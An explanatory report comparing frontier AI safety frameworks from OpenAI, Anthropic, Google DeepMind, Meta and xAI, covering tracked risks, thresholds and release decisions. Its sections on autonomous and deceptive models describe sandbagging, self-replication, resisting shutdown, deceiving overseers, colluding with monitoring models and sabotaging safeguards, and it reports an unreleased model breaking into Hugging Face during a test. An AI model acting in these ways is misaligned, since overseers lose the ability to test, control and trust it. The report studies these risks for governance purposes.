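# Frontier AI safety frameworks compared: the risks they track, what they require before release, and how they respond to competitors

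## What a frontier safety framework is, and which documents are compared

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer sets out which severe risks it tests its most capable models for, what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous, and who in the company decides. Companies give their frameworks different names. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy; OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework; and Elon Musk's xAI has a Risk Management Framework. These frameworks began as voluntary promises and mostly still are, although California and the European Union now require the largest developers to publish something similar.

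Frontier safety frameworks deal with very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, without a numerical threshold, and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. Lesser harms fall under other company rules, such as Anthropic's Usage Policy.

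### The common pattern, with biology as the example

Suppose OpenAI wants to release a new model. One danger is that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. In OpenAI's framework, biological and chemical capability is a tracked category, meaning a kind of risk for which a developer sets a threshold and prescribes a response. The term is OpenAI's, but other developers have equivalents. OpenAI's other two tracked categories are cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

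OpenAI's staff first run evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do. They look for uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from a model, compared with a stated baseline. The baseline matters because a model may answer virology questions correctly and still give little uplift, if a patient reader with a search engine would have found the same answers. OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared.

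OpenAI then compares the results with a threshold, the level of capability or risk at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. It has two for biology. A model reaches High if it can give a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if an expert could use it to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if the model, connected to tools and equipment, could complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without a human. OpenAI explains in a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, that some evaluations can help to rule a threshold out but cannot establish that a model has crossed it, and that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. An internal Capabilities Report covers whether the model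 has reached the threshold.

If the model is over the High threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards, which are any measures that lower the risk from a model. They include refusals, filters, monitoring, limits on who gets access, alignment training (training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend), and protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run elsewhere). For biology at the High level, OpenAI requires security controls that meet a stated standard, and it requires safeguards against misuse before anyone outside the company can use the model. Another internal document, the Safeguards Report, covers which measures are in place and whether they reduce the risk enough. OpenAI bases its release decision on the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with safeguards in place, and not on the model's raw capability.

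The final step is a decision, which at OpenAI begins with a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. Top leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outside experts may advise, but they do not make the decision.

The frameworks complicate this pattern of testing, comparing, safeguarding and deciding in several ways. First, a model may be dangerous before it is released. During internal deployment, when the company that built a model uses it in-house, a capable model can attack the company's own systems or influence how its staff train the next model. OpenAI therefore requires certain safeguards for large-scale internal use once a model reaches High in cybersecurity, and safeguards during development once a model reaches Critical in any category.

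Anthropic has rearranged the last two steps. Since February 2026 it has relied mainly on the Risk Report, a published assessment of its models' risks that it promises to issue every three to six months. A Risk Report covers every publicly deployed model and some that Anthropic uses only internally, and contains an argument about whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, devotes more than sixty pages to the threat of a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) in a high-stakes setting.

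A developer can assess how dangerous its model is in absolute terms, or it can assess the marginal risk, which is the danger the model adds to that already present from other models and tools. Some frameworks also contain a competitor clause, a provision that loosens or tightens a developer's own requirements depending on what other developers do. Anthropic's framework has an appendix of commitments tied to competitors, and OpenAI's has a section on marginal risk.

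Adherence means whether a developer did what its framework says. This is separate from whether the framework is good, since a company can follow an undemanding policy or break a strict one.

### From one proposal to twelve policies

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and OpenAI credits METR with the original proposal for "Responsible Scaling Policies". Anthropic's framework came first, with version 1.0 taking effect on September 19, 2023, according to the version history on its website (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI (2023) followed on December 18 with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which it described as a living document for tracking, evaluating, forecasting and protecting against catastrophic risks.

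In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish their own frameworks. Four more joined later. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies, and its March 2025 edition covered twelve. The December edition, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), also covers twelve, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

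The pattern fits about three quarters of the twelve published policies. METR looked for nine elements in each and found that all twelve include measures to limit misuse of deployed models and some form of accountability. Nine have capability thresholds, which the biology example depends on; Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have none by METR's count. Nine also set conditions for halting a deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Cohere's policy differs from the rest because it deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code more than with catastrophe. METR counted only whether an element was present, so a vague sentence about halting development counts the same as a precise one.

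METR's undated list *Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes six companies that signed at Seoul or afterwards and had not yet published a framework: 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI of China, Mistral AI of France, Inflection AI of the United States, and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices. These eight and the twelve publishers make up the twenty signatories.

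None of the twelve companies is Chinese. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's best-known developers, appear on neither of METR's lists, presumably because they never signed. Some of the missing companies may have published frameworks since METR compiled the list. But based on the list, a comparison of frameworks covers mostly American companies and leaves out some of the rivals whose conduct the competitor clauses are about.

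### The versions

The following sections focus on the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The table lists the latest known version of each policy and OpenAI's document for regulators. A plus sign after a page count means the document has at least that many pages.

| Developer | Document | Version | Date | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2 | April 15, 2025 | 20+ |
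| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | unnumbered | May 28, 2026 | 20 |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | 17+ |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.0 | September 2025 | 10+ |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 1.1 | 2025 | 15+ |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | unnumbered | August 2025 | – |

The last three rows are the least certain because they date from the end of 2025, when METR made its comparison. Google DeepMind reportedly updated its framework in April 2026, and Meta and xAI may have replaced theirs too, so statements about these three apply to the editions named and may be out of date.

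Anthropic's framework changes fastest. The company published four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, then five between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite that, among other things, ended Anthropic's commitment to keep its own risk at an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Later updates have been smaller but not trivial. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in Anthropic's governance, the power to approve the outside reviewers of Risk Reports, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Older comparisons can therefore mislead. METR's December 2025 edition describes Anthropic's version 2.2, which set required safeguards for each capability threshold, a structure Anthropic no longer uses.

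Anthropic can change some of its plans without changing the policy or its version number, because it has moved them into a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as a set of public goals and not hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company removed one goal on October 19, 2026. That goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic judged that it had met the goal before its target date of January 2027.

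OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, by contrast, has stayed the same while the company's models have advanced. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, gives two causes. OpenAI had found that its forthcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and during a test, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

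No new version seems to have appeared by mid-November 2026. On September 1, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity under the existing framework. On November 5, it gave another model the same rating, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

This matters because version 2 is unfinished at the level these models have reached. OpenAI wrote it in April 2025, when by its own account even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Version 2 sets standards for safeguards and security controls at the High level, but for Critical it says only that OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Everything OpenAI has specified since then is in posts outside the framework,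 such as *Path to Astra*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated November 18, describes further practices: "safety cases", which OpenAI calls a new process; a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to outside customers; and training of frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI's rules for now consist of version 2 and these posts, which are easier to change than the framework.

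### Two documents, one for the public and one for the law

OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a voluntary policy and a separate document for legal purposes. Anthropic says why in the voluntary one: it wants to keep that policy to its most central measures, and where the law demands more, or something different, it will use separate documents. Its Frontier Compliance Framework plays that part. OpenAI's equivalent is the Frontier Governance Framework, which does double duty as the framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (also known as Senate Bill 53) calls for and as the public summary of the one that belongs to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. (Microsoft has a policy with the same title, which is a different thing.)

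OpenAI's two frameworks differ most in what they count as a disaster. The voluntary one, the Preparedness Framework, starts at thousands of people dead or gravely injured. The legal one covers a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. Its financial bar is more than a hundred times lower than the voluntary framework's. Even so, its second and third tiers for biological and chemical weapons repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word, so the two documents would class the same model the same way for those risks.

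OpenAI's legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, adds two categories to those in the Preparedness Framework, harmful manipulation and loss of control, though OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and sets no tiers for it. The Preparedness Framework lists the safeguards required at each threshold, including the halt to development at Critical. The Frontier Governance Framework has only a general rule that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose residual risk is above an acceptable level, and it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for the details of who decides. It also applies only to models that meet the legal definitions, which depend partly on how much computing power went into training.

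OpenAI's voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, is more useful for a comparison than its legal document, the governance framework, because it contains the specific thresholds and responses. The binding parts of the legal document are mostly general. When OpenAI announced the governance framework in May 2026, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). There is still a fair case for using the legal document, since California obliges large developers to comply with the framework they publish, whereas a company can rewrite a voluntary policy when it likes, as Anthropic has often done. But OpenAI can also change the legal document on its own initiative, provided it publishes a justification within 30 days of any material update.

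The voluntary policy is therefore the one to read for thresholds, release requirements and competitor clauses. The legal document covers risks that the voluntary policy leaves out, and it matters for adherence because a regulator can hold a company to it.

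## Which risks each framework tracks

A developer has to decide which risks to track before it can set thresholds or run tests. If the developer leaves out a dangerous ability, a model can become very good at it without crossing any threshold, and the company has not committed to any response. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all track biological and chemical weapons. Their lists otherwise differ, and the companies explain only some of the differences.

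Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all replaced the framework versions that METR compared in December 2025. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on April 17, and Meta renamed its Frontier AI Framework the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* with the second version.

### How a risk gets onto the list

OpenAI makes a capability a tracked category if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

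- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm in that area.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for the harm.
- Severe: there is a plausible threat model, meaning an account of who would do what with the capability, that ends in severe harm.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome, at that scale, with that kind of perpetrator or for that cost, using the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
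- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy it.

OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's earlier framework helped to shape these criteria.

Biological risk counts as "net new" under OpenAI's definition, even though people made biological weapons long before AI, because the definition considers scale, perpetrator and cost. A state laboratory could have produced a known pathogen decades ago, but a novice could not, so a novice with a weapon is a new outcome. And because OpenAI compares with a world without frontier AI, the risk stays new even if every competing chatbot gives the same help.

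A capability has to meet all five criteria, so even a very grave risk can be left off the list. In version 2, for example, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from its tracked categories to its research categories, a lower class that it studies without setting thresholds. Its stated reasons are that a bomb-maker needs fissile material and specialised equipment, which a chatbot cannot supply, and that much of the necessary expertise is classified, so OpenAI cannot fully study the question outside a classified setting.

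The physical barriers are a good reason to worry less. Secrecy is a weaker reason, because it makes a risk harder to measure without reducing it. But a threshold would be of little use if nobody at the company could test for it, and OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous weapons questions, tests those refusals, and plans to work with US national security officials on how to assess the risk.

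Google DeepMind's staff choose which risks to track by considering a wide range of them, using the company's own classifications, internal expertise and outside research. They pick the domains where they think significant or severe harm is most likely to come from future models. For each domain, they trace the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and set a threshold, called a Critical Capability Level, at the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow one of those paths. This approach is sensible, but unlike OpenAI's, it has no criteria that a risk must meet to be tracked, so an outsider cannot easily tell which risks would be excluded.

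Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no criteria of this kind. Instead, in each Risk Report, Anthropic must explain how it decided which catastrophic risks to assess, and must cover at least the threats in the policy's threshold table. Anthropic can therefore add a risk to its reports without changing the policy.

### How much harm counts

For OpenAI, a harm is severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. This is the most precise of the voluntary definitions. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many smaller harms.

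Anthropic describes the harm behind some of its thresholds but gives no single number for it. For novel chemical and biological weapons, the harm is an event with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. For misaligned models, it is sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. For automated research, Anthropic refers to threats to international security and rapid disruption of the global balance of power.

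Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels cover "severe" harm, and version 3.1 of its framework added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is "significant" but less than severe. The post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a team member at the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the earlier warning but criticises the framework for not explaining how "significant" and "severe" harm differ in practice. The two levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are otherwise almost the same, so readers have little else to distinguish them by. Meta refers to "severe, large-scale outcomes".

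Suppose criminals use a model to shut down hospital computers across a country, causing thirty deaths and $5 billion in losses. This would fall well short of severe harm as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines it, but would exceed the $1 billion threshold in OpenAI's legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework. Anthropic probably would not call it catastrophic, because it uses that term for existential threats and destabilised global systems. Google DeepMind could class it as significant or severe.

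The difference between OpenAI's two harm definitions has limited effect, because the legal document's upper two tiers for cyberattacks, like those for biology, closely follow the Preparedness Framework's thresholds. In the voluntary framework, the harm definition matters mainly when OpenAI decides which capabilities to track and where to set the thresholds. After that, its staff compare a model's capabilities with those the thresholds describe, with little reference to the number of deaths.

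### The lists side by side

In the table, "threshold" means the developer has defined a level of capability or risk that calls for a response. "Under study" means the developer names the risk and is working on it but has not settled on a threshold, and "absent" means the risk has no category of its own. For Meta, "covered" means the company names the risk as one of its areas, with or without a threshold. OpenAI has two columns because its voluntary and legal documents differ.

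| Risk | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Google DeepMind 3.1 | Anthropic 3.4 | Meta 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Covered |
| Nuclear and radiological | Under study | Under study | Threshold, shared with biological and chemical | Absent | Absent |
| Cyber | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Absent | Covered |
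| AI research and self-improvement | Threshold | Threshold, within loss of control | Threshold | Threshold | Absent |
| Misalignment or loss of control | Under study | Exploratory tiers | Threshold, lower level | Threshold | Covered |
| Manipulation | Absent | Under study | Threshold, exploratory | Absent | Absent |

xAI has no column. It is one of the nine developers with capability thresholds in the count by METR, but a count does not show which risks the thresholds are for.

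The companies' practices on nuclear and radiological weapons may differ less than their entries in this row. Google DeepMind treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one domain, so nuclear weapons formally fall under a threshold, but this does not show how much the company tests its models for nuclear risks. OpenAI's legal document also has a category for all four, but its upper tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. Anthropic referred to all four in its change log when it added a threshold for state weapons programmes in March 2025, but the thresholds in version 3.4 name only chemical and biological weapons. The change log has no explanation for the narrower wording.

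AI research is an unusual risk to track, because a model that does research well harms nobody directly. OpenAI is concerned that AI progress could speed up until its oversight can no longer identify and reduce new risks. Google DeepMind has a similar concern about society's overall ability to manage AI risks. Anthropic's category is the widest, since it includes fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, where fast progress could upset the balance of power between states. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, which it considers easier to assess and more likely to suit AI systems' current strengths.

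### Autonomous and deceptive models

OpenAI is the odd one out on misalignment. Anthropic has a threshold for misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and Google DeepMind has a Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances, such as whether it is in a test). Meta added a section on loss of control in its second version. OpenAI keeps the same concerns among its research categories, with a potential response to each:

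| Research category | What OpenAI means | Potential response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carrying out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction | If the model is High or Critical in a tracked category, require a safeguards report on misalignment |
| Sandbagging | Performing differently in safety tests than in real conditions | Find a way of testing that overcomes it, or assume a cautious upper bound |
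| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown, acquiring resources and committing crimes that add up to severe harm | Make it a tracked category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceiving people, colluding with the models that oversee it, or sabotaging safeguards | If the model is High or Critical in a tracked category, require safeguards that withstand this behaviour |
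| Nuclear and radiological | Helping someone create a radiological threat or get closer to a nuclear one while undetected | Heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government |

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework split the tracked category Model Autonomy into three parts. AI self-improvement remained a tracked category because OpenAI saw a distinct risk of rapid acceleration that would be hard to follow and possibly impossible to remedy. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became research categories because OpenAI thought their threat models were not yet mature enough. Other research categories are included for a different reason. Sandbagging, for example, harms no one by itself but can make a dangerous model look safe in every other test.

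Two of OpenAI's responses apply only if the model has already reached High in biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement, so a deceptive and very autonomous model below all three thresholds would trigger neither. Such a model could still do severe harm by OpenAI's own account, because its definition of autonomous replication describes severe harm from a model that does not use the abilities in the tracked categories. OpenAI plans to respond by making replication a tracked category, but gives no date or trigger for doing so.

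Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for autonomous replication. In October 2024 the company changed this to a "checkpoint" that led to more testing but not automatically to stronger safeguards, because it judged that the abilities it had first described did not need the next level of protection. It has since addressed the subject again through its threshold for misaligned models, which depends on a model's skill, how much people rely on it, and what it can access. In the near term, Anthropic expects this threshold to apply mostly inside large AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

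Google DeepMind also used to treat misalignment as a separate, exploratory domain. Version 3.1 merges it with AI research, presumably because, as the GovAI post suggests, the two involve similar threats and need similar measures. The post calls the stealth level arguably the most important new level but criticises its wording as vague. It is unclear which evaluations would show that a model had reached it. OpenAI's complaint about immature threat models therefore has some merit, since a company can set a threshold without knowing how to measure whether a model has reached it.

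Still, OpenAI's practice now goes beyond its list of tracked risks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August after the Hugging Face breach, the company wrote that deception and unauthorised access would create increasingly serious risks as models gained abilities such as hacking. It now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. If OpenAI's rewritten framework still treats misalignment as a research topic, it will lag behind the company's own rules for training runs.

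### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own that September, though the two decisions are less opposed than they appear.

OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle persuasion by other means. OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, forbids using the company's products to manipulate political views. OpenAI also restricts the use of its tools for campaigning and lobbying, and investigates influence operations. In the framework itself, OpenAI adds that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and says it supports state legislation on tracing the origin of AI-generated content.

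OpenAI writes that persuasion does not fit the criteria for inclusion, but does not say which of the five it fails. It is probably severity, because the same sentence refers to the definition of severe harm. A campaign that swings an election may cause no deaths and no measurable economic loss.

Safety experts disagreed about the revision as a whole. According to Fortune (2025), several praised the clearer categories and the attention to newer threats such as autonomous replication, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, voiced concerns. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risk areas, and warned readers not to rely on OpenAI's list of changes because it was incomplete.

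Google DeepMind's category is narrower than persuasion in general. It covers only models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in certain high-stakes settings, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) still called the threshold exploratory.

However, it has a way to measure manipulation. Researchers record participants' views on a subject, then randomly assign them to one of three groups: one without AI, one with a model that has no explicit instruction to steer them, and one with a model explicitly instructed to steer them. Afterwards, the researchers measure attitudes again, along with behaviour. They compare both how well manipulation works and how readily a model attempts it. The difference between the explicit-steering group and the group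 without AI is a kind of uplift, similar to the uplift measured in biology tests.

Manipulation returned in OpenAI's legal document in May 2026. OpenAI argues there that monitoring after release often deals with the risk better than evaluations before it. This is reasonable for influence operations, because an operation might consist of thousands of harmless-looking posts from hundreds of accounts, with the harm visible only in the pattern. An experiment on individual participants would miss it. But monitoring starts only once the model is available, and it gives OpenAI no reason to delay the release of an unusually persuasive model. Google DeepMind's threshold could provide such a reason if the company comes to trust the measurement.

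Anthropic has no manipulation threshold either. Its policy discusses manipulation as something a misaligned model might do to its users, which is a different problem from a person using a model to manipulate the public. Anthropic leaves non-catastrophic societal concerns to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts.

### A model that is good only at hacking

A model could be exceptionally good at finding software flaws and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of them) but ordinary in everything else. Such a model would be no help with pathogens, could not replace a research team, and would show no sign of deceiving its users.

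OpenAI's framework covers the model under cybersecurity. If the model is capable enough to reach High or Critical, staff must produce a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report. This case is realistic, since OpenAI rated Astra Critical in the same category. The cyber tiers in OpenAI's legal document would also apply if the model meets the legal definition of a covered model.

A High rating could have effects beyond cybersecurity. OpenAI notes that a hacking model with long-range autonomy might get around the company's monitoring and its sandboxes (sealed environments for running untrusted code), which could damage OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. Our model has no such autonomy, but OpenAI would have reason to check for it.

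Google DeepMind also has a cyber threshold, which the model would trigger if it reached the Critical Capability Level. Below that level, it would get less formal attention than a model with comparable weapons risks, because the new Tracked Capability Levels do not cover cyber risks. An "alert threshold" partly compensates by warning staff that a model may reach the critical level before its next full assessment. Google DeepMind does not appear to have a separate compliance document, so the case would fall under a single framework.

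Meta's framework would also cover the model, since cybersecurity is one of its three areas. xAI's framework would cover it only if its thresholds include cybersecurity.

The model would cross none of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy. It cannot help with chemical or biological weapons, which rules out two. The threshold for misaligned models applies only to systems that people rely on heavily and that have broad access and some capacity for subterfuge. The threshold for automated research applies only to models that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic mentions weapons development as a field where automated research would be dangerous, but finding software flaws is far less than automating a large research team, and Anthropic is not yet evaluating that field.

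A Risk Report would still cover the model after its release. Anthropic may use that report to discuss threats beyond the four in its table, but the policy does not require the company to discuss this one.

Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework probably covers cyber, because it has to satisfy the same California law as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which lists cyber offence among its categories. This is an inference from the law, not from the wording of Anthropic's document. If it is right, the hacking model would trigger Anthropic's compliance framework but no threshold in its voluntary one, while at OpenAI it would trigger both the legal and the voluntary framework.

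Anthropic's voluntary policy covers only the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, which apparently do not include cyberattacks. There is a case for leaving them out, since even a costly cyberattack is less likely than a pandemic to threaten human survival. But the decision is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own advice to lawmakers. The Advanced AI Framework, its June 2026 proposal for legislation (Anthropic, 2026), would require developers to test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk, including offensive cyber operations, and show how they had reduced them.

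### Harm that builds up slowly

Frameworks work best for harms with a clear beginning, such as an attack or a model's escape. Slow harms are harder to fit into them. Suppose a few popular chatbots gradually changed how people form political opinions. Each conversation would have little effect, but after fifteen years voters would be easy to steer, independent newspapers would have lost their readers, and elections would no longer remove bad governments.

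Two of OpenAI's five criteria are that a risk be plausible and net new. The scenario is plausible in the sense that one can describe a causal pathway for it. It is also arguably net new, because nobody in 2021 could hold a private, tailored conversation with hundreds of millions of people at almost no cost.

Measuring the risk is harder. An experiment like Google DeepMind's can detect a change in participants' attitudes, but a test before release cannot show whether small effects will fade within a week or accumulate for years.

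Whether the case meets the severity test depends on which harms count. The loss of working elections is neither a death nor a financial loss, so the case fails on a literal reading. It passes only if one includes later consequences, such as a war or an economic collapse that a better government would have avoided. The more remote the consequence, the weaker the claim that the chatbots caused it.

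Under the last criterion, a harm must be either instantaneous or irremediable, so fifteen years of gradual decline could qualify if nobody could reverse it at the end. OpenAI itself tracks self-improvement partly because the risk is potentially irremediable, although faster research does no immediate harm.

The criterion is sensible because a company has less need to prepare for a harm before release if people can notice and correct it as it develops. Suppose AI costs workers hundreds of billions of dollars in wages over a decade. That would meet OpenAI's financial threshold, but governments could respond with taxes, benefits and retraining, so the harm would probably count as remediable and fail the criterion. "Feasible" is a weak test, though, because a remedy can be feasible every year and still never happen if each year's harm is too small to force anyone to act. In the chatbot example,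 people might also lose the ability to notice the problem as it gets worse.

The other frameworks cover slow harm unevenly. Anthropic's general definition of catastrophe would include it, since global systems can become unstable slowly. Its threshold for misaligned models explicitly includes sabotage whose consequences arrive later. But none of its thresholds fits the chatbots in this example, which nobody has sabotaged and which have no hidden aims. Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold comes closer, but it covers misuse, and nobody is misusing the chatbots.

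OpenAI's legal document comes closest to covering drift. Its manipulation category includes efforts to undermine democratic processes, and its definition of harm includes more than a numerical threshold for deaths and losses from a single incident. But the category is more about strategic distortion and coordinated campaigns than about drift.

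## How capable a model must be to cross a threshold

OpenAI and Anthropic both track biological weapons, but a model could cross one company's threshold without crossing the other's. Suppose a model helps an experienced virologist design a dangerous new virus that she could not have designed alone. OpenAI would rate that ability Critical, its highest level. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons applies to a model that can stand in for a leading specialist. The model might not meet that threshold, because the virologist it helped is already a leading specialist.

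### Capabilities, outcomes and scores

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mostly define a threshold by describing a capability. OpenAI rates a model High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new route with no ready precedent. It then describes these thresholds more specifically for each category it tracks. A description can cover dangers that nobody has yet written a test for, but staff have to judge whether test results show that a model has the capability described.

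In version 1.1 of its framework (2025), since replaced, Meta based its thresholds on catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with low or moderate skills, and on scenarios that could lead to them. A model was critical if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of those scenarios, and high if it gave significant help without making the whole scenario possible. Taken literally, "uniquely" means that a model that could guide a novice through an entire attack would not be critical if a rival's freely available model could do the same. OpenAI avoids this problem by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021, whatever its rivals have released since.

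xAI uses benchmark scores. Under its August 2025 framework, it deploys a model only if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as questions about making biological weapons, and has a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. An outsider with the same questions could check both numbers, which nobody can do with a phrase like "meaningful assistance".

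But xAI's limits measure how a model behaves rather than what it can do. A model with extraordinary knowledge of pathogens passes if it refuses often enough. The 1 in 20 limit is also not obviously strict. If a model's refusals fail at random 4% of the time, someone who tries fifty different phrasings has about an 87% chance of getting at least one answer. A model that lied in 49% of the tests would meet the honesty limit. METR counts xAI among the developers with capability thresholds, but these two limits are closer to tests of safeguards.

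### Biological and chemical weapons

The table shows who gets the model's help, what the developer compares that help with, and what the person could then do. The Google DeepMind row uses the wording of version 3.0 (September 2025).

| Threshold | Who gets the help | Baseline | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Creating a known biological or chemical threat |
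| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody, if the model works alone | None stated | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or new biological one |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | None stated | Creating or obtaining a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and deploying it |
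| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | The best AI models of 2023 | Designing and deploying a new weapon with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Level | Actors with low to medium resources | None stated | Additional expected harm on a severe scale, in reference scenarios |

OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's non-novel threshold concern almost the same kind of person, but Anthropic's also requires that the weapon have catastrophic potential and that the person be able to deploy it as well as make it. If a model enabled a biology graduate to produce enough of a known toxin to kill a handful of people, it would, on a literal reading, meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

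OpenAI treats biological and chemical risks as one category. Because biological threats could be more severe, it prioritizes biological evaluations and uses them as indicators for the whole category, so it tests chemical risks less directly. A model that was unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology could therefore get too low a rating.

Google DeepMind's wording refers to resources, not skill, which makes it hard to classify an expert with little money or an amateur with a lot. OpenAI and Anthropic could classify both more easily.

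In May 2026 Anthropic revised its second threshold, which covers novel weapons. The only explanation in its change log is that the revision was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic now asks whether a model can functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to developing such weapons.

The footnotes describe a well-resourced team as, for example, one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programmes. They describe the scarce experts as world-leading specialists, of whom there may be a few hundred. Anthropic therefore has to ask whether the model would let such a team carry out the whole project without the specialist it would otherwise have had to recruit. A model that halved the team's laboratory time would not cross the threshold if the team still needed the specialist.

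This standard is demanding, and clearer than "significant help", the phrase Anthropic still uses for non-novel weapons. But nobody can ethically run the decisive experiment, in which one team tries to build a pandemic weapon with the model and another tries without it. Anthropic therefore has to use tests of separate steps and expert opinion to judge whether a model meets the standard.

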